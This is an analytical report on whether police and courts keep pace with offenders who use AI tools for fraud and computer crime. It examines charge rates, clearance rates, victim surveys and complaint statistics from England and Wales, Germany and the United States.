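# Can law enforcement keep pace with individual offenders who use AI?

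## The question and the terms it needs

Police, prosecutors and courts deal with only part of the crime that takes place, and the size of that part depends on how much crime people commit and how many cases the system can handle. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools that write text and code, imitate voices and generate video let one person attempt more crimes than before, including some that used to require skills the person lacks. Enforcement capacity grows more slowly, because a force has to win a budget and then recruit and train people. Whether law enforcement can keep pace with individual offenders who use AI depends partly on measurement and partly on what "keeping pace" means. Most of the evidence comes from fraud and computer crime, so a fraud report is a sensible place to start.

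### From a victim's report to a court

Report Fraud's September 2026 release, *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*, describes a victim who invested money after seeing what looked like a video of a well-known celebrity promoting the scheme. Investment frauds made up the largest share of the reports in which victims named AI as a factor. In England and Wales, several people can stop any such report before it reaches a judge.

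If the victim tells nobody, the matter ends there. Otherwise, the victim may tell the bank, which can stop a suspicious payment and will normally pass the incident on, or the local police, who will usually refer the victim to the national reporting centre. Many people who are referred never report to the centre, the City of London Police told the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks the quality of official figures, for its 2025 review of fraud statistics.

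The national centre is Report Fraud, which the City of London Police runs. It issues a crime reference number and passes the report to its own analysts, but it does not investigate. On 4 December 2025 it replaced Action Fraud, which took reports, and the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, which assessed them, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026).

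Most reports stop at triage, the decision about which reports to investigate and which to close or keep only as intelligence. Under the old system, analysts linked reports from different parts of the country and picked out those with the highest risk, threat or harm. Experienced reviewers then applied what Supporting Victims' *What happens when you report to Action Fraud?* (2021) calls a viability test, which asked whether the report or linked series gave a force definite lines of enquiry. According to the police inspectorate's *How do forces, Action Fraud, and the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau work* (HMICFRS), the bureau looked for a bank account, postal address, internet address or telephone number that might identify an offender. It also helped if the offender seemed to be within the jurisdiction. A fake celebrity video provides none of this by itself, though the account that received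 the money might.

Which?'s *Scam victims ignored by police fraud reporting system*, an investigation by the consumer organisation from about 2019, found that an algorithm was already scoring reports before staff read them, and that staff might never read a minority of them, for instance where a panicked victim had left out the bank details. The commander in charge defended the practice, saying staff could not go through 800,000 contacts a year by hand. In the year to March 2025, the bureau referred the equivalent of 4% of recorded fraud and computer misuse offences to police forces, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025). A victim cannot normally demand a review of a decision not to refer, because the review scheme generally covers cases in which police have identified and interviewed a suspect, according to Report Fraud's *FAQs*.

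A report that passes triage goes to a police force, usually the one covering the area where the suspect seems to be. Officers there triage it again, based on threat, risk, harm and local priorities. They also decide whether to open an investigation, according to *What happens after you report fraud?*, a government guide from Stop! Think Fraud. Which? found that some forces aimed to investigate every fraud they received, while others rejected most. An investigation can still fail if officers find no suspect, the evidence against a known suspect is too weak, or the victim withdraws.

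If the case gets this far, a police decision maker judges whether the evidence is sufficient, as Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) charging guidance requires. Prosecutors generally need a realistic prospect of conviction and a public interest in prosecuting, a test that CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020) sets out for computer misuse cases. They should quickly drop cases that fail this test and that further investigation cannot fix. Under the CPS code, they may advise the police but cannot direct them. If the case is prosecuted, the court may still acquit the defendant.

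Some frauds do end in a conviction. City of London Police's *Former charity finance employee sentenced for stealing nearly £92,000* (2026) describes a man who was jailed for diverting a breast cancer charity's money into his own bank account. His employer knew who he was and the account was in his name, whereas the maker of a celebrity video may be a stranger in another country, and so harder to trace.

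Even when nobody investigates a report, analysts can ask banks and other companies to shut down the accounts, websites and phone numbers listed in it. This is called disruption, which means action against infrastructure, accounts or money that need not involve an arrest. The bureau sent 170,856 such requests in the year to March 2017, according to Action Fraud's *Fraud and cyber crime national statistics*.

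### Measuring enforcement

The enforcement ratio is the number of enforcement actions divided by the number of offences. The actions may be arrests, charges or convictions. The offences may be recorded (reported and entered in an official count) or survey-estimated (based on what a sample of the public told researchers had happened to them). Action Fraud recorded about 355,000 fraud and computer misuse offences in the year to March 2025. Frauds contributed by two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, brought the official total to about 1.28 million. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which interviews people at home, estimated 4.7 million incidents in the year to September 2024. The same number of charges therefore gives a ratio about thirteen times higher on the smallest count than on the largest. The survey also leaves out crimes against businesses, which the recorded count includes.

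The charge rate is the share of offences for which someone is charged or summoned to court. According to the technical annex to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales* (2025), a charge counts even if the court later acquits. Officials cannot link fraud outcomes to individual offences, so they compare one year's charges with the same year's offences, although many of those charges come from older cases. The resulting rate was under 0.5 per cent of recorded fraud and computer misuse offences in the year to March 2025. It is a rough guide to police activity, not the exact chance that a given fraud leads to a charge.

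Many countries publish a clearance rate instead, the share of recorded offences that police count as solved. In Germany that means police have named a suspect, while in the United States it usually means an arrest. These differences in definition can outweigh any real difference in police performance. In England and Wales, 13,026 fraud offences closed in the year to March 2025 with a known suspect and a willing victim but too little evidence, while 5,530 closed with a charge. Germany's definition would count both groups as cleared.

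This report also uses two legal categories. The CPS's *Cyber / online crime* defines cyber-dependent crimes as those that offenders can commit only through online devices and in which a device is also the target, such as hacking. In England and Wales, most fall under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Cyber-enabled crimes are older offences that computers allow people to commit on a larger scale. The celebrity video is a cyber-enabled crime because fraud in English law requires only a dishonest false representation and an intention to gain by it or to cause someone loss. One case can involve both categories, for example when a hacker steals customer records and uses them to apply for loans.

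### How AI amplifies one person

An AI-amplified offender is a person or very small group that uses AI tools to commit more offences, or more skilled or severe ones. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) uses a classification by the criminologists Hayward and Maas that separates crimes with AI, crimes against AI systems and crimes by AI. Individual offenders who use AI fall under crimes with AI. Campedelli thinks criminologists should also study how autonomous agents interact with each other, but police and courts are still set up to find a human suspect.

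AI may let the same person commit more offences. A fraudster who once typed every message can have a model write to, and answer, far more victims. Reports multiply while the number of suspects stays the same, so the extra work falls on the staff who receive and sort reports. But a busier offender also leaves more traces for analysts to connect. A package of linked reports sent to a force may contain one offence or hundreds, and one arrest could account for them all. These packages also make the statistics volatile. Fraud referrals to forces doubled to 50,715 in the year to March 2025, and the Metropolitan Police received about 23,000 of the 26,000 extra offences, partly because of one very large case.

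AI may also turn people into offenders who previously lacked the skill. Criminal markets had begun to do this without it: TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* describes services that rent out malicious software and so let people with limited technical ability run sophisticated attacks. Bundling is little help here. A thousand new offenders with one victim each require a thousand investigations and, if those succeed, a thousand charging decisions, which puts the strain on detectives, prosecutors and courts. (Beginners may make more mistakes and be easier to catch, which would offset some of this.)

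Each offence may also do more harm, even if the number of cases stays the same, because the deception is more convincing or the attack reaches a more valuable target. Police forces rank cases by harm, so a few serious cases can take investigators away from many lesser ones. Where the damage is irreversible, an arrest comes too late, so police have to put more effort into prevention.

Real figures tend to mix these effects. Report Fraud counted 193 reports in which victims identified AI as a factor in 2024–25 and 956 in 2025–26, while the losses in them rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The average loss per report therefore rose too, from about £6,200 to £10,000. It is unclear from these figures whether existing fraudsters became busier or new ones arrived. The figures also depend on victims noticing the AI, which is less likely when the fake is good, and 193 is very small compared with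 the 355,000 offences that Action Fraud recorded in the same year.

### Why fraud and computer crime carry the evidence

One reason is the volume of these offences. The City of London Police estimates that fraud and cyber crime make up around half of all offences in the UK, and fraud alone accounts for about two-fifths of the crime measured in the national survey. Changes in offending or enforcement should show up sooner in numbers that large than in, say, homicide figures.

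These crimes also suit AI tools unusually well, because the offender works at a distance through text, voice, images and code, and can approach thousands of people at once. This distance leaves police with little of the tangible evidence, such as camera footage, that helps them with other crimes. Action Fraud estimated in 2016–17 that around half of the fraud and cyber crime reported in Britain came from abroad. When suspects are abroad, police need legal help from other governments, and requests for it often move too slowly to preserve digital evidence, according to TechTarget.

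Finally, this is where criminal use of AI is best documented, because victims keep messages and videos, and companies hold records of the accounts involved. This evidence may not apply well to other offences. Burglary still requires someone to enter a house, and rare attacks with very severe consequences provide few cases to study.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

Law enforcement might keep pace by holding the enforcement ratio steady, so that charges rise as fast as offences. It might hold deterrence steady, so that crime looks no more attractive to a potential offender than before. Deterrence depends largely on the certainty of punishment, which is the chance of being caught and punished. Or law enforcement might hold total harm steady, whatever happens to charges.

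A hypothetical example shows how these terms differ. Suppose 100 fraudsters each commit ten frauds a year, each fraud costs its victim £1,000, the fraudster keeps all of it, and police charge ten of the fraudsters. AI then changes this in one of three ways.

| Situation | Frauds | People charged | Charges per 100 frauds | Each offender's yearly risk of a charge | Each offender's yearly takings | Total loss |
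|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10% | £10,000 | £1 million |
| More frauds, smaller losses | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 10% | £10,000 | £1 million |
| More offenders, more charges | 2,000 | 20 | 1 | 10% | £10,000 | £2 million |
| Larger frauds | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10% | £50,000 | £5 million |

If the same 100 people each commit fifty frauds, but banks block most of the money and the average loss drops to £200, the enforcement ratio falls by four-fifths. This happens even though no offender is less likely to be caught or earns more, and victims as a group lose the same amount as before.

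Suppose AI removes a skill barrier and the number of offenders doubles to 200. If police also double their charges, the charge ratio and each offender's risk stay the same, but losses double. Suppose instead that frauds become larger, so that a fraudster can make £50,000 for the same risk that used to bring £10,000. The ratio again looks healthy, but deterrence has weakened and losses are five times as high, and neither change would appear in the charge statistics.

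### Two expectations

Many people expect offenders to gain more from AI than law enforcement will. An offender can adopt a tool the day it appears, with no procurement process, legal review or duty to explain the results in court. Offenders can also tolerate frequent failure, because they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. Professional Security's *Fraud questions for London* reports that a speaker at a 2026 fraud session in London said criminals can rent AI tools cheaply and use them to operate "at a much greater scale" than when they phoned victims or typed emails themselves.

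Others expect enforcers to gain more, because they have information and powers that an individual offender cannot get. Each victim sees only one fraud, but police can pool reports from a whole country and search them for a shared account number. They can also compel the production of evidence, seize servers and make arrests. Companies will act on their requests too. TechTarget notes that the FBI's Recovery Asset Team froze $679 million in 2025 after victims reported quickly, and that its process for stopping fraudulent transfers had a 58% success rate.

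## Police and court records on how many offences end in a charge

If offenders gain more from AI than the police do, charges should fall relative to offences. Official records are fairly good evidence of how low the enforcement ratio already is, but poor evidence of whether it is rising or falling. England and Wales has unusually full records for fraud and hacking because a single national bureau handled the reports and collected the results until December 2025.

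### From 4.2 million frauds to 5,530 charges

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), estimated from its household survey that people experienced about 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. The official recorded count for that year was 1,225,778. The bureau referred 50,715 fraud offences to police forces, and forces closed 5,530 with a charge or court summons. The table compares these numbers with the previous year's and with those for offences under the Computer Misuse Act. Everything below the top row comes from the Home Office. The row for known suspects totals all outcomes that imply police had identified someone, including charges, cautions and cases they dropped for lack of evidence.

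| Stage | Fraud, year to March 2024 | Fraud, year to March 2025 | Computer misuse, year to March 2024 | Computer misuse, year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey-estimated | 3.2 million | 4.2 million | about 1.0 million | 692,000 |
| Recorded | 1,214,639 | 1,225,778 | 40,832 | 55,576 |
| Referred to forces | 24,870 | 50,715 | 3,388 | 2,202 |
| Closed with a known suspect | 21,813 | 26,738 | 1,461 | 1,094 |
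| Charged or summonsed | 3,699 | 5,530 | 147 | 61 |

Dividing the fraud charges by recorded frauds gives 0.45%, or one charge for every 222 offences. Dividing them by the survey estimate gives 0.13%, or one in 760. A year earlier the same sums gave 0.30% and 0.12%. On either count, then, enforcement gained a little ground on fraud in a year when the survey estimate grew by 31%. (There are good reasons not to make much of this, which come below.)

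Most fraud cases drop out before a detective sees them. Referrals were equivalent to 4% of recorded frauds, so even if forces had charged someone for every offence they received, the charge rate would have been about 4%. Doubling the share of referrals that led to a charge would have raised the charge rate from 0.45% to 0.9%.

That year, the bureau changed how it chose cases, aiming for the reports most likely to lead to enforcement. Forces closed 12,552 frauds without finding a suspect, down from 16,296, a fall the Home Office attributes to the new criteria. That gain was partly offset later in the process by a 31% rise in cases with a known suspect and a willing victim but too little evidence.

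### Which frauds belong in the count

Three-quarters of the recorded frauds came from Cifas and UK Finance, which pass on reports from their members. According to ONS, before December 2025 police kept these as information reports and classified only reports made directly to Action Fraud as crimes. The official total included both. The 5,530 charges equal 1.8% of Action Fraud's 299,046 offences, four times the usual figure. This is an upper limit because some of the charges may have arisen from industry reports.

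The 1.8% figure is probably the more useful one for a victim deciding whether to report. It is still low, and it is an average across reports with very different chances of leading to a charge.

The household survey leaves out businesses, while the recorded count includes them, so dividing the recorded count by the survey estimate does not give the share of frauds that victims report. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) cites an estimate of 6.04 million frauds in a year against UK businesses with more than one employee. Adding these to the household estimate gives about 10.2 million frauds, and charges then amount to 0.05% of the total, or roughly one in 1,850. This total is crude because the business figure covers the whole UK and a different period, and because one stolen card can make victims of both the cardholder and the bank. But it does show that the share of frauds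 that end in a charge could be lower than 0.13%.

The charge rate for large frauds is very likely above 0.13%, because police forces favour harmful cases. ONS estimates that about 3 million of the household frauds involved a loss, and that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of them. Only 11% of the loss-making frauds, or about 330,000, cost £1,000 or more. If all 5,530 charges had concerned frauds of that size, the charge rate for them would have been 1.7%, which is the upper limit.

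The recorded number of charges is also too low by an unknown amount. The Home Office requires police forces to report their fraud outcomes, but other agencies that sometimes lead investigations don't have to and may not. The bureau also revises each year's outcomes as late records arrive. I don't expect either correction to raise the share of offences that end in a charge from half a percent to five percent, but either could matter when comparing two consecutive years.

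### How a few large cases move the national rate

The figure of 5,530 refers to offences, not people. Each offence in a package of linked reports gets its own outcome, so one defendant can account for a noticeable part of a year's charges.

Most of the doubling in fraud referrals came from the Metropolitan Police, which had one very large case. Referrals to all other forces rose by about 14%, from 20,036 to 22,883, according to Home Office figures. Figures for smaller forces can also vary sharply from year to year. Leicestershire, for example, received 1,581 fraud offences one year and 360 the next.

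The Metropolitan Police received 27,832 fraud offences that year and closed 3,732, fewer than it had closed the year before, so most of the new offences were presumably still open. If 10,000 of them end in charges in a single later year and nothing else changes, the national charge rate will rise from 0.45% to about 1.3%, even though police will be no more likely to catch anyone else.

Two large investigations may similarly explain much of the 49% rise in fraud charges. City of London Police reported that its judicial outcomes were 283% higher in 2024/25 than the year before, and linked the rise to those investigations. In the Home Office figures, fraud outcomes of all kinds at that force rose from 375 to 2,610, while all other forces together recorded 1,000 fewer than in the previous year. The published tables do not split each force's outcomes by type, so it is unclear how many of the City's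 were charges.

It is also hard to work out an offender's own risk from the ratio, because police can charge one person with several frauds at once. Suppose that every fraudster commits 100 frauds a year, so that 42,000 people commit the 4.2 million. If police charge one fraud for each person they catch, then 5,530 charges mean that 13% of fraudsters face a charge in a given year. If police charge ten frauds per person, only 1.3% do. Both fit the same published ratio, but a potential offender would presumably see them very differently.

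### Computer misuse

Charges for hacking and related offences are even rarer. The 61 charges in the year to March 2025 equal 0.11% of recorded offences and about 0.009% of the survey estimate (one in 11,300). A year earlier there were 147, or 0.36% of recorded offences.

Over that year, recorded offences rose by 36%, which ONS attributes mainly to reports of hacked social media and email accounts, while the survey estimate of offences fell by 32%. The charge ratio fell by about 70% using recorded offences and about 40% using the survey estimate. With so few charges, one or two multi-offence cases could produce much of the change. The bureau's new selection rules also cut computer misuse referrals by 35%, so part of the fall reflects a decision about which cases to pursue.

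Police forces closed 68% of their computer misuse cases without identifying a suspect, compared with 29% of their fraud cases. Even when they had a suspect, they brought charges in only about one in five frauds and about one in 18 computer misuse offences. Most of the other cases with a suspect failed because the evidence was too weak or the victim did not support further action. These figures suggest that a tool that helped police identify hackers would lead to few extra charges unless it also produced evidence that prosecutors could use.

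### Comparison with other crime

The charge rate for what the Home Office calls victim-based offences (violence, sexual offences, theft, robbery and criminal damage) rose from 6.3% in the year to March 2025 to 7.3% in the year to March 2026. The rate for theft, the closest of these to fraud, rose from 7.3% to 9.1%, even though police found no suspect in around 70% of thefts.

These rates use a better method than the fraud rate, because officials can trace each charge to its offence. The fraud method divides all charges made in a year by all offences recorded in that year. For victim-based crime in the year to March 2025, it gives 7.8% instead of 6.3%. That difference is far too small to explain why the fraud rate is about a seventeenth as high. Using Action Fraud's own reports instead of the full fraud count narrows the gap more, to about four to one.

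Tracing charges back at the end of the year also has a drawback, because it understates the charge rate for offences that take a long time to investigate. Rape cases that ended in a charge took a median of 434 days, and the charge rate for rape at year-end was 2.8%, which officials expected to rise as cases finished. Fraud investigations are often slow too, so a fraud rate calculated this way might at first be even lower than the current one.

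The longer trend is a reason to be cautious about blaming AI for low charge rates. The rate for victim-based crime fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% in the year to March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It then rose while AI tools were spreading. In the latest year, charges rose by 12.8% and recorded offences fell by 2%.

Fraud enforcement seems to have weakened over a similar period. EMM Legal's *Fraud Strategy 2026–2029 Announced* reports that prosecutions have fallen by 56% since 2015, but it is a law firm's summary of the government's plans, which is a weak source for such an important figure. Recorded fraud almost tripled between the years to March 2013 and March 2025, though changes in the industry bodies' membership affected the count.

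Records become less useful after the charge. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice System Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that crimes resulting in a charge rose by 16% to 550,800 in the year to March 2026. Convictions for indictable (more serious) offences rose by only 6%. Court delays are one possible reason for the difference. The ministry advises against dividing convictions by prosecutions because its database records the magistrates' court and Crown Court stages separately, sometimes in different years and under different main offences. For the same reason, multiplying the fraud charge rate by a conviction rate from these tables would not reliably give a fraudster's chance of conviction.

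### The missing year

The Home Office left fraud and computer misuse out of its outcomes bulletin for the year to March 2026 because it had agreed that City of London Police could suspend the supply of data while moving from Action Fraud to Report Fraud. It promised to release the chapter later. The last annual bulletin with figures on fraud charges is therefore the one for the year to March 2025. Victims' reports that mention AI rose about fivefold in the following year, which the bulletins' fraud figures don't yet cover.

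Offence counts have since become available again. In *Crime in England and Wales*, released in October 2026, ONS lists 348,944 frauds reported directly to Report Fraud in the year to June 2026, up 15%, and 405,990 from Cifas, up 8%. UK Finance supplied about a million information reports, up 79%, mainly because the service worked more closely with its members. Report Fraud also recorded 62,241 computer misuse offences, up 9%. ONS thinks improvements to the reporting system caused some of the growth in direct reports, Cifas reports and computer misuse. The release doesn't include charge figures.

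The change will make old and new charge rates hard to compare. Police now classify Cifas reports as crimes if they meet the official counting rules, but still treat UK Finance reports as information. If forces again charged 5,530 frauds, the rate would be about 0.32% counting all three sources, as the old total did, or 0.73% leaving out UK Finance. Someone comparing these rates with the earlier 0.45% could report either a sharp fall in enforcement or a sharp rise, even though police had charged the same number of frauds.

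The series was never robust. The statistics regulator removed the accreditation of recorded crime figures in January 2014 over doubts about the underlying data, and has not restored it for fraud. According to an improvement plan published by ONS, Report Fraud will have built-in automated audits, which should improve the data for future years but cannot repair the break in the series.

### Germany and the problem of location

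Unlike the British figures, the German ones separate cases by where the offender acted. Germany's federal criminal police office, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), publishes the *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, an annual report on crimes against computer systems and networks. In 2025 police recorded 126,034 cases in which the offender acted inside Germany and cleared 31.4% of them. They recorded another 207,888 in which the damage occurred in Germany but the offender was abroad or in an unknown place, and cleared 2.0%. In total, police cleared about 43,700 of 333,922 cases, or 13%.

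The fifteenfold gap between domestic and other cases overstates how much crossing a border reduces an offender's risk, because the way cases are sorted widens it. In the great majority of cases outside the domestic count, police do not know where the offender was. Identifying a suspect will often settle that question, and a solved case may then move into the domestic count. Some of the unsolved cases were probably the work of people in Germany as well. Borders can still hinder investigations. The BKA says that legal obstacles and uncooperative foreign authorities can stop police from identifying suspects even when they have promising leads. The size of the sorting effect is unknown, but it does not affect the combined rate of 13%.

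The combined clearance rate also depends on the mix of cases. Domestic cases fell by 4.1% in 2025, while the others rose by about 3%. If police had cleared the same share of each group in both years, that shift alone would have lowered the combined rate from 13.6% to 13.1%. If AI translation and voice tools help more people abroad target Germans, the rate would keep falling even if German police worked as well as before. Britain's rate could fall for the same reason, since the Home Office says over two-thirds of fraud cases have an international element.

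German police count a case as cleared once they have a named suspect, so the nearest British equivalent is the row for known suspects in the table above. That row covers 2.0% of recorded computer misuse offences and 2.2% of recorded frauds, or up to 8.9% of the frauds reported to Action Fraud. Germany's clearance rate is still higher, but its category includes computer fraud, much of which would count as ordinary fraud in Britain, so the comparison is weak evidence of which police are more effective.

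### An older American estimate

The best-known American figure comes from *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), by the Washington think tank Third Way. It compared enforcement actions with the incidents victims had reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and calculated about 3 arrests per 1,000 incidents, or 0.3%. Because many victims never report, it suggested that the real rate might be nearer 0.05%, which implies that victims report about one incident in six.

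The estimate is now dated and hard to update. Federal prosecutors often charge online scams as wire fraud, but that offence covers almost any fraudulent scheme that uses an interstate call, message or bank transfer, and can include an executive lying to investors by telephone. Counting every wire-fraud case would overstate enforcement against online crime, while omitting state and local prosecutions would understate it. Complaints are also an imperfect denominator, because victims file them without any police check that a crime took place. A current ratio would need arrest data from all levels of government, sorted by whether the crime happened online.

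### What each ratio can support

| Ratio | Value | Reasonable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud charges per recorded fraud, England and Wales, year to March 2025 | 0.45% | Rough level of police output | Three-quarters of the count is industry reports; the recording rules changed in December 2025 |
| Fraud charges per Action Fraud report, same year | up to 1.8% | Average prospects of a victim's own report | Some charges may stem from industry reports |
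| Fraud charges per survey-estimated fraud, same year | 0.13% | Order of magnitude for fraud against the public | The survey omits businesses, but the charges may not |
| Computer misuse charges per recorded offence, same year | 0.11% | Showing that charges are very rare | Only 61 charges, so the trend is fragile |
| Computer misuse charges per survey-estimated offence, same year | 0.009% | Order of magnitude only | As above, and the survey omits businesses |
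| Charges per victim-based offence, England and Wales, year to March 2026 | 7.3% | Benchmark and trend for other crime | Some cases are still open at year-end |
| Cleared cybercrime cases, Germany, 2025 | 13% (31.4% domestic, 2.0% abroad or unknown) | How often police identify a suspect | Identification is not a charge; solving a case can change its group |
| Arrests per reported incident, United States, Third Way | 0.3% | Historical comparison | Published in 2018 and based on unverified complaints |

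## Victim surveys and complaint counts on whether offending is growing

Recorded crime can rise because more victims report offences, even if offending does not. A victim survey avoids this problem. Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit a sample of households and ask people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the previous 12 months, including any they told nobody about. Statisticians scale the answers up to the whole population. Changes in police recording do not affect the result, and the method has stayed comparable since 1981, so ONS prefers the survey to police records for tracking fraud and computer misuse. The survey has sampling error, and it misses victims who never learn of the crime.

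The ONS estimated 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, up 11% from the year before and 34% from the year to March 2017, the earliest comparable year. It also estimated 817,000 computer misuse incidents, up 23% from the year before but 54% below the 2017 figure.

### Whether the rise began with generative AI

The survey's labels make its estimates look more recent than they are. People interviewed in July 2025 described crimes as far back as July 2024, and those interviewed in June 2026 described crimes up to May 2026. The estimate for "the year to June 2026" therefore covers almost two years, and June 2025 is the only month that every interview covered. The table treats earlier surveys in the same way, and its third column is calculated on the assumption that interviews and crimes were spread evenly over time.

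| Survey year | Month at the centre of the period | Share of crimes after ChatGPT's release | Frauds | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2017 | March 2016 | 0% | 3.4 million | 1.8 million |
| To March 2024 | March 2023 | about 75% | 3.2 million | about 1.0 million |
| To March 2025 | March 2024 | 100% | 4.2 million | 692,000 |
| To June 2025 | June 2024 | 100% | 4.1 million | 663,000 |
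| To June 2026 | June 2025 | 100% | 4.5 million | 817,000 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found that mentions of AI in fraud discussions on Dread, an underground forum, soon rose about twentyfold. But fraud against households was still slightly below its 2017 level in the survey centred on March 2023, and the big jump appeared a year later. This timing is hard to reconcile with a large immediate effect of AI on fraud. A delayed effect fits better, since offenders needed time to learn the tools and the tools improved, but other changes between 2023 and 2024 could also explain the jump. The survey also has no estimates for the years to March 2021 and March 2022, because the pandemic stopped face-to-face interviews.

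The kinds of fraud that grew are a better clue to AI's role than the dates. In the latest year, the rise came from bank and credit account fraud, such as unauthorised use of someone's card details, which grew by 13% to 2.8 million incidents. In the year to March 2025, according to ONS, victims had no contact with the offender in 90% of such frauds. Cloned voices and chatbots could not have been used to persuade those victims. AI could still help to steal the card details, for instance by tricking someone at a company that holds them. All other household fraud stood at about 1.7 million incidents in both the year to March 2025 and the year to June 2026.

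Those other frauds, which include fake shops, advance fees and bogus investments, had grown by 88% since 2017. They account for essentially all of the net rise in fraud between 2017 and 2025, so persuasion should not be dismissed as a cause. But judging by ONS's rounded figures, roughly half of their growth had happened by the year to March 2024, so much of it came too early for AI to explain.

Computer misuse incidents fell by 32% in the same survey year that fraud rose by 31%, which is some evidence against the view that AI quickly turned unskilled people into successful hackers. The recent increase in computer misuse came from unauthorised access to personal information, which rose by 29% to 689,000 incidents. This may be the start of a trend, but one year's rise from a low base is weak evidence.

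*Unintentional Consequences* (2025) found a more dramatic result in weekly reports to Chainabuse, a website where people report cryptocurrency scams. It used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend before an event and tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards. Reports jumped by about 722 a week when ChatGPT came out, and then grew by about 10 more each week than the earlier trend implied. The jump seems too sudden for offenders to have adopted ChatGPT and used it to scam people who then filed reports. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed that month, which could have sent more people to Chainabuse. The method cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other events at the same time.

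### American complaints before and after ChatGPT

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has long collected complaints in the United States. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. Losses were 26% higher than in 2024, but the growth since ChatGPT's release looks less unusual when compared with the FBI's earlier totals.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Change, 2019–2022 | Change, 2022–2025 |
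|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 467,361 | 800,994 | 1,008,597 | +71% | +26% |
| Reported losses | $3.5 billion | $10.3 billion | $20.9 billion | +194% | +103% |
| Average loss per complaint | $7,500 | $12,900 | $20,700 | +72% | +61% |

All three measures grew faster in the three years before ChatGPT than in the three years after. The earlier period is a poor baseline, because the pandemic moved much of daily life online and complaints rose by 69% in 2020 alone. Growth might also have slowed even more without AI. Still, these totals alone give no indication that something new began in late 2022.

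The mix of complaints did change in 2025. Complaints about people impersonating government officials rose by 87% to 32,424, and those about investment fraud rose by 52% to 72,984. Both crimes depend on persuasion, which AI tools can help with. But phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, although writing a convincing phishing message is among the easiest criminal uses of a language model. Over the same two years, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Such large opposite movements are probably due in part to how people filed complaints or how the FBI sorted them, so some of the overall fall may not reflect a drop in phishing.

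### What it means when a victim mentions AI

For 2025, the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, or 2.2% of all complaints. Losses in these complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. The FBI tags any complaint that refers to AI, so the tag does not establish that the offender used it.

The AI tag on complaints misses cases in which the victim did not notice the use of AI. In business email compromise, an offender poses as a manager or supplier by email to divert a payment. A language model can write such an email well and leave no obvious trace. Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about this crime (0.5%) mentioned AI. The share was 6% for investment fraud, where a fake celebrity video is easier to suspect. Victims are also unlikely to know whether an offender used AI to choose targets or write code.

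The tag can overcount too. A victim may wrongly assume that a voice was cloned, or may complain about a fraudulent "AI trading" product that involved no AI. Even where the offender did use AI, the fraud might have happened anyway. The FBI puts AI-tagged investment losses at $632 million and all investment losses at more than $8 billion, and takes the gap as evidence that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

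AI-tagged complaints involved an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, accounts for 71% of the AI-tagged losses. The average loss to investment fraud was $145,000 in AI-tagged complaints and $118,500 in all complaints.

Scaling the figures up for unreported crime does not reveal how much of it involves AI. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that online crime cost $148.2 billion in 2025 and AI-enabled fraud $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so AI's share stays at 4.3%. That share would be accurate only if victims who mention AI were as likely to complain as other victims.

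British victims mention AI much less often. Report Fraud's first annual assessment counted 956 such reports, up from 193 the year before. That is equal to about 0.3% of the frauds that people report to it directly, roughly an eighth of the American share. The gap is more likely to come from differences in what the two systems ask victims and how staff label the answers than from fraudsters using AI eight times as often against Americans. Neither share is therefore a good estimate of how often offenders use AI.

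The assessment is more useful for showing what victims encounter. Fake endorsements dominate the investment cases, but victims also described manipulated images, fake websites and chatbots, and some believed that offenders had cloned their voices to get past telephone banking checks. The fivefold rise is harder to interpret because victims heard more about deepfakes over the year and the reporting system changed partway through it. Even if all 763 extra reports reflected new crimes, they would be under 2% of the growth in direct fraud reports over roughly the same period.

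### Attacks on businesses

The household survey leaves out businesses, which are attractive targets for an offender with better tools. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), partly fills that gap. Between August and December 2025, researchers asked businesses and charities about the previous 12 months.

| Share of UK businesses affected | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
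|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Any cyber crime | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Ransomware attack | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Phishing affected 38% of businesses, down from 42% two years earlier, and attacks in which someone impersonated the business or its staff fell from 17% to 12%. AI-written text and cloned voices should help these kinds of attack most.

The percentages count businesses that noticed at least one attack, so they would not change if attacks on one firm rose from ten to a hundred. Businesses' answers about how often they noticed attacks also showed no change, although the share of affected charities that noticed attacks at least weekly rose from 18% to 26%. In interviews, staff said phishing had become easier to carry out and more common. One large firm was blocking over 1,000 attempts a week. DSIT could not tell whether attacks had increased or the firms' software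 had become better at detecting them.

There are some signs of greater harm. The share of affected businesses that lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%. But most attacks still achieved little, and the median cost of a business's most disruptive attack was £0.
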